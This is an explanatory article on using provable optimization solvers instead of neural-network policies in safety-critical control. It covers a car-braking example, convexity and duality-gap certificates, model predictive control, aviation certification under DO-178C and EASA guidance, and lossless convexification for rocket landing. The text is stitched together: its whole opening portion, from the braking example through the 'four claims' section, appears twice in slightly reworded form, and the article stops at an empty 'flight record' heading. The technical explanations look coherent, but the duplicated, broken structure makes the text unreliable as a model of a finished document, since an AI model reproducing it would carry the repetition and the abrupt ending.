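# Replacing learned components with verifiable optimization in safety-critical AI systems

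## Learned policies, solvers and what certification asks for

Many machines and computer programs choose their actions with a learned policy, a rule whose parameters engineers fitted by training. The rule is usually a neural network. For some of those choices, engineers can instead use a solver, a program that takes a mathematically stated problem and returns a solution or reports that none exists. Mathematicians can often prove properties of a solver before it runs, for instance that it approaches the best answer and finishes within a known number of steps. Engineers have used solvers, or tables that solvers computed in advance, to land rockets, keep aircraft apart, steer drones and dose insulin. More recently, researchers have attached solvers to language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions. How much replacing a learned policy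 with a solver improves safety depends on what has been proved and what the proof assumes. People in civil aviation have debated this kind of evidence for decades, and aviation's rules are a good standard of comparison for other fields.

### One braking decision, made twice

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall 50 metres away, and a controller has to choose how hard to brake.

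To build a learned policy, engineers train a network on examples that each pair a speed and a distance with a good braking rate. A small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 1,185 adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers until the outputs closely match the examples. Given a speed of 20 and a distance of 50, the trained network might return 5.1 metres per second squared, which is a good answer.

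An engineer can describe the network's layout and training data, and report its average error on examples held back from training. If the network stops the car in each of 10,000 fresh test situations, the engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, as long as situations on the road resemble those in the test. For a network this small, verification software can also bound the output over a whole range of speeds and distances, though the work grows quickly with the size of the network. But nobody can identify which of the network's 1,185 parameters represent the rule "stop before the wall".

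For a solver, the engineer has to write the problem down first. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Say the car should stop 10 metres short of the wall. Then 400/(2a) may be at most 40, so a must be at least 5. The brakes can deliver at most 8. Among the permitted rates the gentlest is best, and a² is a reasonable measure of harshness. The whole problem is:

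minimize a², subject to 5 ≤ a ≤ 8.

The quantity to minimize is the objective, and the conditions that limit the choice are the constraints. The answer is 5, and each number in the problem has a meaning that another engineer can dispute. If the wall is moved to 30 metres, the car needs to brake at 10 or more, but the brakes can still deliver at most 8. The problem is then infeasible, meaning that no choice satisfies all the constraints. The network still returns a number in this case, whereas a solver reports that the problem is infeasible, and the engineer can decide beforehand what the car should do then, presumably brake fully.

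### Convexity and the duality gap

Real problems have hundreds of unknowns and can't be solved by inspection. Convexity makes some of them tractable. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a². A set of permitted choices is convex if everything between any two permitted choices is also permitted, as in the range from 5 to 8. A convex problem minimizes a convex function over a convex set.

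A local optimum is at least as good as every nearby permitted choice, and a global optimum is at least as good as every permitted choice. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also global. If a more distant permitted choice were better, a small step towards it would stay within the constraints and lower the objective, so the starting point would not be a local optimum.

A solver that only searches locally can miss the best way round an obstacle. Suppose something blocks the road from one metre left of the centre line to one metre right of it, the car sits 0.2 metres right of centre, and the objective is to minimise the square of the sideways distance moved. Passing on the right gives an objective value of 0.8² = 0.64, and passing on the left gives 1.2² = 1.44. Both are local optima, and the obstacle lies between them. A solver that starts on the left and only takes steps that reduce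 the objective will stay on the left and return the worse answer.

Even on a convex problem, a solver rarely reaches the exact optimum. It improves a guess step by step and then stops. Engineers can use duality theory to bound how far the result is from the optimum without knowing the optimum itself. In the braking problem, they add a term for the stopping constraint, weighted by a multiplier λ ≥ 0, to the objective a². This gives a² + λ(5 − a). For every permitted a, the term 5 − a is zero or negative, so the expression is never larger than a². Its smallest value over all a, permitted or not, is 5λ − λ²/4, which occurs at a = λ/2. No permitted braking rate can make a² smaller than this, so each λ gives a lower bound on the optimal value.

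Suppose the solver stops with a = 5.2 and λ = 9. The cost is 27.04 and the floor is 45 − 20.25 = 24.75. The difference, 2.29, is the duality gap, and it proves that the cost at a = 5.2 is at most 2.29 above the minimum. If the solver runs a little longer and reaches a = 5.01 and λ = 9.9, the cost falls to 25.1001, the floor rises to 24.9975, and the gap shrinks to 0.1026. The true excess over the optimum of 25 is then 0.1001, which is slightly less than the gap and can never exceed it.

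Anyone can confirm this with two numbers and some arithmetic, without knowing how the solver found them. The pair (a, λ) is therefore a certificate, meaning data delivered with an answer that lets a simple checker confirm a stated property of that answer. For convex problems that meet a mild technical condition, the gap between the answer's cost and the lower bound can shrink to zero. For non-convex problems, the highest available lower bound may be well below the lowest possible cost, in which case a gap remains even for an optimal answer.

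### Planning again at every moment

The car can revise its choice as it drives. In model predictive control, the controller optimizes a plan for the near future, applies the first step, measures the situation and plans again, typically many times a second. The routine is the same in larger problems, but the controller solves for a list of future actions instead of one braking rate.

Replanning corrects part of the model mismatch, the difference between the real system and the equations that a solver or proof assumes. If worn brakes deliver only four fifths of the braking rate the controller commands, a single command of 5 yields 4, and the car needs 50 metres to stop, which brings it right up to the wall. With constant replanning, the commanded rate gradually rises because the car is moving faster and is closer to the wall than planned. A few metres before the intended stopping point, the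 required rate passes 8, the problem becomes infeasible, and the controller falls back to full braking. The car stops about 9 metres from the wall, a metre closer than the specification (the formal statement of what a component must do) allows, but much farther away than with the single plan.

### Four claims inside the word "verifiable"

People who call a solver-based controller verifiable may have any of four claims in mind.

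The weakest requirement applies only to the mathematical problem, which must have an optimum that some algorithm can reach. The braking problem easily meets this requirement because it is convex and its permitted range is not empty.

Convergence is a separate matter, because an algorithm can fail even on a good problem. One simple method for the braking problem starts with the multiplier λ at zero, computes the matching braking rate λ/2, and raises λ by s times the shortfall 5 − λ/2. With s = 1, the distance between λ and its best value, 10, halves at every step, so ten steps bring λ within 0.01 of that value. With s = 5, each step overshoots the best value by 1.5 times the previous error, and λ swings back and forth forever. The problem is the same in both cases, but only the first choice of s comes with a proof that the method converges.

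Even when a method is proven, the code that implements it may round numbers badly, mix up units or overrun. If a controller plans ten times a second, its worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take on its actual hardware, must be under a tenth of a second. Otherwise, a brake command could arrive too late. Researchers have proved such properties for real solver code.

The last claim is that the specification and the model fit the world, and the other three claims do not help establish it. For example, the same car may be on a slick road where the tyres can slow it by at most 3.5 metres per second squared, whatever the command. At the start the problem is convex, the algorithm converges, the code runs on time and the duality gap is tiny. Each successive plan passes every check until about 23 metres before the wall, where the car is still doing 14.6 metres per second and the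 solver first reports that no permitted braking rate is enough. The car hits the wall at 7 metres per second. The proofs were all valid, but they showed only that the car would stop in time if it slowed at the commanded rate, which it did not do on this road.

Friction is only one of the things that can be wrong in the written problem. If the distance sensor sits two metres behind the nose of the car, every certified plan stops the car two metres too close. If the brakes take half a second to engage, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow, which uses up the whole margin. Proofs about the solver cannot reveal such errors, because they start from the written problem. Engineers can find them by testing the brakes on wet roads or by having a colleague check where the sensor is mounted.

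An engineer can also make the constraint more pessimistic. Assuming that the brakes deliver only 70% of the commanded rate raises the minimum command from 5 to about 7.1, which makes stops harsher for passengers on every dry day. This assumption is safer, but it is still false on the slick road, where the brakes deliver less than 70%.

A learned policy faces the same difficulty, but with training examples instead of equations. If the examples include wet roads and the network's inputs show that the road is wet, the network may well brake better than the formula. I think the solver's advantage here is that people can read its assumptions and test them one at a time, which is a narrower advantage than its advocates sometimes suggest.

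## Learned policies, solvers and what certification asks for

Many systems choose their actions with a learned policy, a rule whose parameters engineers fitted by training, usually a neural network. For some of those choices, engineers can instead use a solver, a program that takes a mathematically stated problem and returns a solution or reports that none exists. Mathematicians can often prove properties of a solver before it is used, such as that it approaches the best answer and finishes within a known number of steps. Engineers have used solvers, or tables that solvers computed in advance, to land rockets, keep aircraft apart, steer drones and dose insulin. More recently, researchers have attached solvers to language-model agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions. How much safer such a replacement makes a system depends on what was proved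 and what the proof assumes. Civil aviation has debated this kind of evidence for decades, and its rules are a good standard of comparison for other fields.

### One braking decision, made twice

A car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a wall 50 metres away, and a controller has to choose how hard to brake.

To build a learned policy, engineers gather examples that each pair a speed and a distance with a good braking rate, then train a network on them. A small network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 units and one output has 1,185 adjustable numbers. Training changes these in small steps until the outputs closely match the examples. Given a speed of 20 and a distance of 50, the network might return 5.1 metres per second squared, which is a good answer.

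An engineer can describe the network's layout and training data, and report its average error on examples held back from training. If the network also stops the car in each of 10,000 new test situations, the engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, as long as situations on the road resemble those in the test. For a network this small, verification software can also bound the output over a whole range of speeds and distances, though the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. But nobody can identify which of the network's 1,185 numbers encode the rule "stop before the wall".

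For a solver, the engineer has to write the problem down first. A car that brakes steadily at a rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. Say the car should stop 10 metres short of the wall. Then 400/(2a) may be at most 40, so a must be at least 5. The brakes can deliver at most 8. Among the permitted rates the gentlest is best, and a² is a reasonable measure of harshness. The whole problem is:

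minimize a², subject to 5 ≤ a ≤ 8.

The quantity to minimize is the objective, and the conditions that limit the choice are the constraints. The answer here is 5, and each number in the problem has a meaning that another engineer can dispute. If the wall were 30 metres away, the car would need to brake at 10 or more, but the brakes can manage only 8. The problem would then be infeasible, meaning that no choice satisfies all the constraints. A solver reports this, and the engineer can decide beforehand how the system should respond (presumably with full braking), whereas the network still returns a number as usual.

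### Convexity and the duality gap

Real problems can have hundreds of unknowns, too many to solve by inspection. Convexity makes some of them tractable. A function such as a² is convex because a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A set of permitted choices is convex if every choice between two permitted choices is also permitted, as in the range from 5 to 8. A convex problem minimizes a convex function over a convex set.

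A local optimum is a choice that no nearby permitted choice improves on, and a global optimum is one that no permitted choice improves on. In a convex problem, every local optimum is also global. If a distant permitted choice were better, a small step towards it would satisfy the constraints and lower the objective, so the starting point would not be a local optimum.

A solver can return the worse of two routes round an obstacle. Suppose something blocks the road from one metre left of the centre line to one metre right of it, the car is 0.2 metres right of centre, and the solver minimises the square of the sideways distance moved. The objective is 0.8² = 0.64 for passing on the right and 1.2² = 1.44 for passing on the left. Both are local optima, and the obstacle lies between them. A solver that starts on the left and only moves downhill will stay there and return the left-hand route.

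Even on a convex problem, a solver rarely lands exactly on the optimum, because it improves a guess step by step and then stops. Duality theory can bound how far the result is from the optimum without knowing the optimum itself. In the braking problem, we add the stopping constraint to the objective a², weighted by a number λ ≥ 0, which gives a² + λ(5 − a). For every permitted a, the term 5 − a is zero or negative, so this expression is never larger than a². Its smallest value over all a, permitted or not, is 5λ − λ²/4, reached at a = λ/2. No permitted braking rate can make a² smaller than this value, so each λ gives a lower bound on the optimum.

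Suppose the solver stops with a = 5.2 and λ = 9. The cost is 27.04 and the floor is 45 − 20.25 = 24.75. The difference, 2.29, is the duality gap, and it proves that the cost at a = 5.2 is at most 2.29 above the optimum. If the solver runs a little longer, to a = 5.01 and λ = 9.9, the cost falls to 25.1001, the floor rises to 24.9975, and the gap shrinks to 0.1026. The true excess over the optimum of 25 is 0.1001, slightly less than the gap, and it can never be more than the gap.

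Anyone can confirm this with two numbers and some arithmetic, without knowing how the solver found them. The pair (a, λ) is therefore a certificate, meaning data supplied with an answer that lets a simple checker confirm a stated property of that answer. For convex problems that meet a mild technical condition, the gap can shrink to zero. For non-convex problems, the highest available floor may be well below the lowest possible cost, in which case a gap remains even when the answer is optimal.

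### Planning again at every moment

In model predictive control, the car's controller optimizes a short plan, applies its first step, measures the situation and plans again, typically many times a second. In larger problems, the controller follows the same routine but solves for a list of future actions instead of one braking rate.

Replanning corrects part of the model mismatch, the difference between the real system and the equations that a solver or proof assumes. Suppose worn brakes deliver only four fifths of the braking rate the controller commands. A single command of 5 then yields 4, and the car needs 50 metres to stop, which takes it right up to the wall. With constant replanning, the commanded rate rises because each measurement shows the car faster and closer than planned. A few metres before the intended stopping point, the required rate passes 8, the problem becomes infeasible,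 and the controller falls back to full braking. The car stops about 9 metres from the wall, which is a metre closer than the specification (the formal statement of what a component must do) allows but much better than the single plan achieves.

### Four claims inside the word "verifiable"

People who call a solver-based controller verifiable may have any of four claims in mind.

The weakest requirement applies only to the mathematical problem, which must have an optimum that some algorithm can reach. The braking problem easily meets this requirement because it is convex and its permitted range is not empty.

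An algorithm can fail to converge even on a good problem. One simple method for the braking problem starts with the multiplier λ at zero, then repeatedly computes the matching braking rate λ/2 and raises λ by s times the shortfall 5 − λ/2. With s = 1, the distance between λ and its best value, 10, halves at every step, and ten steps bring λ within 0.01 of that value. With s = 5, each step overshoots, the errors grow, and λ swings back and forth for ever. The proof of convergence holds only for small enough s.

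The solver's code may also round numbers badly, mix up units or run past its deadline. If a controller plans ten times a second, its worst-case execution time, the longest the program can take to produce a plan on its actual hardware, must fit within a tenth of a second. Researchers have proved such properties for real solver code.

The last claim is that the specification and the model fit the world, and the other three claims do not help establish it. Suppose the same car is on a slick road where the tyres yield at most 3.5 metres per second squared, whatever the command. The problem is convex, the algorithm converges, the code runs on time and the duality gap is tiny. Each successive plan passes every check until about 23 metres before the wall, where the car is still doing 14.6 metres per second and the solver first reports that no permitted braking rate is enough. The car hits the wall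 at 7 metres per second. The proofs were all correct, but they showed only that the car would stop in time if it slowed at the commanded rate, and on this road it did not slow at that rate.

Friction is only one way for this to happen. If the distance sensor is two metres behind the nose of the car and the written problem omits this offset, every certified plan stops two metres too close. If it omits a half-second delay before the brakes engage, the car travels another 10 metres, which is the whole margin. Proofs about the solver cannot reveal such errors because they take the written problem as given. Brake tests on wet roads can reveal them, as can a colleague checking where the sensor is mounted.

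An engineer can also make the constraint more conservative by assuming that the brakes deliver only 70% of the commanded rate. This raises the minimum command from 5 to about 7.1, which makes stops harsher for passengers on every dry day. On the slick road, the brakes deliver less than 70%, so the assumption still isn't conservative enough.

A learned policy has the same problem, except that it depends on training examples instead of equations. If the examples include wet roads and the inputs show that the road is wet, the network may well brake better than the formula. The solver has a fairly narrow advantage here, which is that people can read its assumptions and test them one at a time.

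### Proving the solver or checking each answer

One way engineers can support the claims about convergence and code is to verify the solver once, before use, by proving that for every input in a stated range the program returns an answer within tolerance by the deadline. This takes a lot of work because the proof must cover the algorithm, the rounding and the processor's timing, but afterwards the engineers know that an answer will arrive for any input in that range.

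Developers can instead leave the solver unproved and check each answer. For the braking problem, the checker needs only a few lines of code to confirm that a lies between 5 and 8, that λ is not negative, and that the gap is below the tolerance. This is far easier to prove correct than a whole solver. The check does not depend on where the answer came from, so a neural network could produce a and λ, and bad values would be rejected. However, the checker cannot supply a replacement for an answer it rejects. If the solver hangs, the car is still moving, and the fallback that takes over needs its own safety argument.

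The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) applies similar reasoning in a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators. It suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification, the formal approval of the tool itself, if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. The passage concerns tools that aviation organisations use in their work and does not readily extend to software that flies the aircraft.

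### What DO-178C demands

The main standard for software aboard civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the equivalent ED-12C. DO-178C sorts software into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and the stricter levels require more evidence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise in the code |
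|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, every outcome of every decision, and each condition's own effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No structural coverage required |
| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no objectives |

The required assurance level also depends on the type of aircraft. According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), a system whose failure would be catastrophic requires level A on a large passenger aircraft but may require only level C on many small general-aviation aircraft.

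Testing alone cannot support level A. Regulators want a catastrophic failure on a large aircraft to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this would take some three billion hours without a failure, by the same statistics that gave 3 in 10,000 for the braking network. DO-178C therefore concentrates on how developers build and examine the software. They refine each requirement into more detailed ones and then into source code. They keep links in both directions, so a reviewer can find the code that fulfils a requirement and the requirement that justifies a piece of code. They must also establish the software's worst-case execution time. A supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal proofs as part of the evidence.

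Structural coverage, the right-hand column of the table, measures which code the requirements-based tests reach. Unreached code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. For the line "if the distance is below 60 and the speed is above zero, brake", level C needs only one test that executes it. Level B adds a test in which the car does not brake. Level A needs three tests, one with both conditions true and one with each condition false on its own, to show that either condition can change the outcome.

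This measure does not work for neural networks, because the code is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and the weights determine the behaviour. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The three work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies with an interest in getting machine learning approved, and they openly acknowledge other obstacles. The intended behaviour emerges from data instead of written "shall" statements, and engineers cannot link a weight to a requirement. Developers also train networks on powerful computers and deploy them on small embedded ones, which can subtly change the outputs. Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) had already described fundamental incompatibilities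 between traditional design assurance and parts of machine learning, and noted that the standards predate the field's recent progress.

A solver generally fits the standard better than a network does. An engineer can trace the constraint a ≥ 5 back to the written requirement to stop 10 metres short and forward to a line of code. However, a network's execution time is easier to bound, because it performs the same number of multiplications on every input. Many solvers iterate until the gap is small, so they have no worst-case time until someone bounds the number of iterations.

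### The rules for machine learning in late 2026

EASA addresses this misfit with learning assurance, which covers the data and the training, whereas the older method traces requirements down into code. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained component meets its requirements, generalises and withstands disturbances. One objective is to provide quantifiable bounds on generalisation, meaning performance on inputs not seen in training. Such a bound is perhaps the closest equivalent a network has to a duality gap, but it is a much weaker guarantee because it applies statistically to a population of inputs that must resemble the sample, whereas a duality gap applies to the specific answer computed. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only components trained offline on labelled examples,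 and none at levels A or B.

These are still guidelines and proposals. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had yet to respond to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI, and operations in which the human user may be absent. The addition of symbolic AI could matter for solvers, since a planner that works from written rules might come under AI guidance even though nobody trained it.

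A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American standards organisation, is writing a common industry standard, designated ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026. The target is the third quarter of 2026 in the annual report and 31 December 2026 on EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page, which lists the document as a draft. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. According to The Air Current, it will also cover only frozen models from supervised learning, which excludes reinforcement-learning policies and networks that keep changing in service. EUROCAE plans to study the gaps for reinforcement learning by mid-2027.

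The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has handled AI case by case. Its roadmap, dated August 2024 in FAA (2024) slides, separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Initial approvals concern the fixed kind. Applicants settle novel questions with the agency in documents called issue papers. Collins Aerospace obtained one for a function that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. In this case, a compact neural network replaced a computationally intensive algorithm, the reverse of replacing a learned component with a solver. The function is level D, and the pilot can ignore its recommendation. The FAA also has doubts about ED-324, which it thinks concentrates on the development process at the expense of the finished model. The agency wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small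 changes in the input.

A learned component has no agreed route to certification at levels A and B, while DO-178C covers a solver at any level, as it does other conventional programs. Researchers are looking for such a route. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) builds safety arguments for a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy. The arguments rest on three properties: the stated behaviour is the right one (intent), the product conforms to it (correctness), and anything extra in the product does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). Intent is close to the claim that the specification fits the world and, like that claim, needs a separate argument.

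### The parts of an agent

In the runway system, a neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images, and a flight management system and autopilot steer the aircraft. Engineers can divide an agent built on a language model in a similar way, though some parts are much better suited to a solver than others.

Perception turns raw input into facts. For example, it turns camera images into the distance to a wall, or a web page into a list of prices. Nobody has an equation for what a wall looks like in pixels, so a solver has little to work with. Interpreting a request means turning an instruction such as "pull up by the loading bay" into a stopping point and a margin. This produces the specification, so any mistake made here carries over into every later proof.

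Planning selects a sequence of actions that reaches the goal within the constraints. A solver can do this once the goal and constraints are written down, although many planning problems are not convex and some take too long to solve in practice. Low-level control converts the plan into brake pressure or motor current many times a second, usually with well-understood physics and a hard deadline.

Permission to act is the decision whether a chosen action may go ahead. The rule can be short, such as requiring a human signature for any payment above 500 euros. A program can check this rule exactly, provided it reads the amount from the transaction itself, not from the agent's description.

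## Rocket landing by onboard convex optimization

A rocket that lands on its engines has to come to rest at a chosen point with limited braking force, as the car did on a straight road, but in three dimensions. Engineers have flown solvers for this task since the early 2010s, so there is a flight record as well as a proof. The solvers came before neural networks for this task, and researchers now propose networks as substitutes for them.

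### The powered-descent problem

In *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets*, Blackmore, who works at SpaceX, describes how little room for error there is in landing the company's reusable Falcon 9 rocket. The rocket has to reach zero speed at exactly zero altitude. It crashes if it is still descending when it reaches the ground, and if it stops too high, it starts to climb again and can only cut its engines and fall.

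The guidance computer has to find a thrust history that avoids both outcomes. Malyuta, Reynolds and colleagues (2021), in *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation*, set the problem out in a tutorial on methods that they themselves developed. The unknowns are the lander's position r, velocity v and mass m, and the thrust vector T, all as functions of time. The flight time is also free. The Mars example in *Convex Optimization for Trajectory Generation* starts 1.5 km up and 2 km to one side of the pad, with the lander moving away from the pad at 80 metres per second and falling at 75. The conditions are:

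- **Motion.** Velocity changes at the rate g + T/m, where g is gravity. Mass falls in proportion to the thrust magnitude |T|, by about 6 kg a second at full thrust.
- **Thrust limits.** |T| lies between 4.971 and 13.258 kilonewtons (kN).
- **Pointing.** The thrust stays within 40 degrees of vertical, which limits how far the lander can tilt.
- **Glide slope.** The lander stays above a shallow cone centred on the pad, so that it clears the terrain. One kilometre out, it has to be at least 70 metres up.
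- **Speed and fuel.** Speed stays below 500 km/h, and the lander can burn at most 400 of its 1,905 kg.
- **Landing.** The lander ends at rest on the pad.

The objective is the total of |T| over the flight, which is proportional to the propellant burned. The model treats the lander as a point and uses the thrust direction to represent its attitude. This is reasonable as long as a separate, faster control loop can turn the vehicle.

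The lower thrust limit causes the main difficulty. Rocket engines burn unstably at very low thrust, so once lit they have to push with some minimum force. Two thrusts of 4.971 kN, one tilted 40 degrees to the left and the other 40 degrees to the right, are both permitted. The point halfway between them is a thrust of 3.81 kN straight up, which is below the minimum, so the set of permitted thrusts is not convex. General-purpose methods for nonconvex problems may still find a good trajectory, but Malyuta and colleagues note that these methods are not guaranteed in general to find one, or to prove that none exists.

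### Lossless convexification

In 2005, Açıkmeşe and Ploen published a way to avoid this difficulty for Mars landings. The method, known as lossless convexification, replaces the original problem with a convex one and includes a proof that both have the same optimum.

The first step introduces a slack variable σ, an extra number at each moment that stands for the thrust magnitude. The replacement problem calculates fuel use from σ instead of |T|, applies the engine's limits to σ, and requires only that |T| ≤ σ. The pointing condition also uses σ: the upward part of the thrust must be at least σ times the cosine of 40 degrees. All these conditions are convex. The thrust of 3.81 kN is now permitted, with σ = 4.971. This would require an engine that burns propellant for 4.971 kN but delivers only 3.81 kN, which no real engine does.

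The relaxed problem permits every plan that the original problem permits, with σ = |T|, so its best plan burns no more fuel than the best plan for the original. If the best relaxed plan also satisfies |T| = σ throughout, a real engine can fly it, and it is optimal for the original problem too. The proof therefore only has to show that this equality holds.

The second step deals with mass. The equations of motion contain T/m, a ratio of two unknowns, whereas a convex problem allows only linear equations. New variables remove the ratio: u = T/m, ξ = σ/m and z = ln m. Velocity then changes at the rate g + u, z falls in proportion to ξ, and the slack condition becomes |u| ≤ ξ. The engine's limits, however, now depend on mass:

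ρ_min e^(−z) ≤ ξ ≤ ρ_max e^(−z),

where ρ_min and ρ_max are the smallest and largest thrust. As *Powered Descent Guidance via First-Order Optimization with Expansive Projection* (2023) points out, the left-hand inequality defines a convex set and the right-hand one does not. The usual remedy starts from the mass the lander would have if it had burned at full thrust from the beginning. Around that value, a quadratic replaces the exponential on the left and a straight line replaces it on the right. For a lander heavier than this reference, the quadratic lies slightly above the exponential and the line slightly below it, so any plan that meets the new limits also meets the true ones. Fifty seconds into the Mars example, the line takes away at most 0.7% of the maximum thrust, and the quadratic raises the minimum by less than 0.1%. Strictly speaking, then, only the slack step is lossless.

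The third step is to prove that |T| = σ using Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about optimal control that attaches a time-varying multiplier to each part of the state, much as λ weighted the stopping constraint in the braking problem. This simplified proof ignores the planet's rotation and the pointing, glide-slope and speed limits, and treats the limits on ξ as fixed. Let w(t) be the multiplier on velocity. By the theorem, the optimal u at each moment minimizes w·u among all u with |u| ≤ ξ. Those u form a ball of radius ξ. If w is not zero, the minimum is on the ball's surface, directly opposite w, so |u| = ξ and therefore |T| = σ.

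If w is zero, every u in the ball is equally good and the argument fails. In this problem the multiplier on position is constant and w changes at a constant rate, so w(t) = b − ct for fixed vectors b and c. Therefore w is zero at one instant at most, unless b and c are both zero.

That last case is impossible because the flight time is free. The theorem then requires the rate of fuel use, plus the sum of each multiplier times the rate of change of its state, to equal zero at touchdown. With b = c = 0, only the fuel term is left. Its weight cannot be zero, because every multiplier would then vanish, which the theorem forbids. The fuel term is therefore positive, since the engine cannot go below its minimum thrust, and this contradiction completes the proof.

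Restoring the omitted parts adds conditions to the guarantee. The thrust must be able to steer the lander from any state to any other, which it can. If there is a pointing limit, the planet's axis of rotation must not line up with the local vertical, as it would at a pole. The lander may touch the glide-slope and speed limits only at isolated instants. Engineers can check the glide-slope condition in advance from the thrust limits and the lander's weight, but they have to check the speed condition on the finished trajectory.

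In the Mars example, the solver found a 75-second flight. The path touches the glide slope once in mid-flight and once at touchdown, and never reaches the speed limit. The engine runs at minimum thrust from about 40 to 70 seconds, even though the relaxed problem would have permitted less thrust.

A convex solver also needs no expert starting guess. It finds the global optimum if any plan is feasible and returns a certificate of infeasibility if none is. Before the flight, engineers can bound the number of arithmetic operations it will need. Treating the flight time as a variable would make the problem nonconvex, so the computer solves it for a series of fixed trial times and narrows in on the one that uses the least fuel.

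### What happens when time is cut into steps

A computer has to solve for one thrust per time step, but for almost two decades the proof covered only continuous time. In *Revisiting Lossless Convexification*, Luo, Echigo and Açıkmeşe (2024) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds in discrete time.

The gap comes from the instant at which w can be zero. A single instant has no effect on the flight in continuous time, but on a grid it can determine the thrust for a whole step. In one of their examples, a 1,000 kg craft descends towards the Moon for 60 seconds in ten steps, and the computed thrust falls below the engine's minimum at one of them. Finer grids gave one such violation or none.

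Luo and colleagues prove that the number of violations is at most one less than the number of state variables. With three coordinates of position and three of velocity, at most five steps can violate the minimum, however fine the grid. The theorem holds with probability one after an arbitrarily small random change to the equations of motion, which rules out coincidences that could break the bound. They built an artificial three-variable problem with such a coincidence, in which three steps violated the constraint. Changing one coefficient by a ten-millionth reduced the number to two, the most the theorem allows. They do not expect real missions to need the change.

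Five steps with thrust below the minimum could still matter to an engine. The proposed repair raises the thrust at each of these steps to the minimum and keeps its direction. The lander then ends slightly off target, by a distance roughly proportional to the step length.

The method fails completely when the fixed flight time is too long. When Luo and colleagues gave the same lunar craft 200 seconds instead of 60, the computed thrust was below the minimum at every step. With that much time, the relaxed problem can reach the target while σ stays at its lowest value throughout, and nothing in the objective favours using all the thrust that σ allows. They addressed this by holding the engine at minimum thrust for an initial period and optimizing only the rest of the flight. Seven rounds of bisection set the switch at 98.4 seconds, but one violation remained.

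The original theorem remains useful despite these results, because a few lines of code can check each step's thrust against the engine's minimum before the rocket acts on the plan. Even if a step fails this check, the relaxed problem's optimal value is still a lower bound on the objective value of every permitted plan on the same grid.

### Successive convexification

Lossless convexification works only for problems of the right form. Air drag grows with the square of speed, so it does not fit into linear equations of motion. An extension of the theory covers the thrust limits when there is drag, but the remaining problem is still nonconvex. A point-mass model also cannot represent a vehicle that takes time to turn. *Advances in Trajectory Optimization for Space Vehicle Control* (2021) calls this an inherent limitation, since such a model can limit the vehicle's attitude only through the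 direction of thrust.

Successive convexification handles these cases by solving a series of convex problems. The computer starts with a rough trajectory and replaces each nonlinear term with a straight-line approximation around it. Drag, for example, depends on the square of the speed v. If the rough trajectory has the rocket moving at 200 metres per second at some moment, the computer replaces v² at that moment with the line 40,000 + 400(v − 200). At 190 metres per second the line is 0.3% too low. At 150 it is 11% too low, and a plan based on it would underestimate drag. The algorithm therefore adds a trust region, a limit on how far the new trajectory may move from the old one.

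It also adds virtual control, a fictitious force that keeps the approximate problem solvable when the straight-line equations conflict with the constraints. The objective penalizes this force heavily. After each solution, the computer compares the predicted improvement with the improvement under the true equations. If the two are close, it accepts the new trajectory and may enlarge the trust region. If they differ greatly, it discards the trajectory and tries again with a smaller region. The flight time can be one of the unknowns, so the computer doesn't need a separate outer search to find it.

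The guarantee is weaker in several ways. Malyuta and colleagues state a theorem under which the algorithm converges from any starting trajectory, but only to a stationary point, where no small change improves the plan to first order. This is usually a local optimum, and which one the algorithm reaches depends on the starting guess, just as the car's solver could end up with a path on the worse side of the obstacle.

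More seriously, the theorem does not guarantee that the virtual control ends at zero. If a landing is impossible, the algorithm still converges, but to a trajectory that relies on a force no engine supplies. A nonzero virtual control at the end indicates a problem, but it does not prove that no landing exists. The proof also depends on technical assumptions that the developers say they almost never check in practice, and they recommend a "modify-first-prove-later approach" to adapting the method.

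The number of rounds is not known in advance either. In a lunar study, *Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (2026), the algorithm took 5 to 15 rounds of a few milliseconds each. Each round still has a duality gap, but it measures the distance from the optimum of that round's approximation, so it gives little information about the real problem. An engineer can still, with little computation, simulate the final thrust history with the full equations to see where the rocket ends up.

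### The flight record

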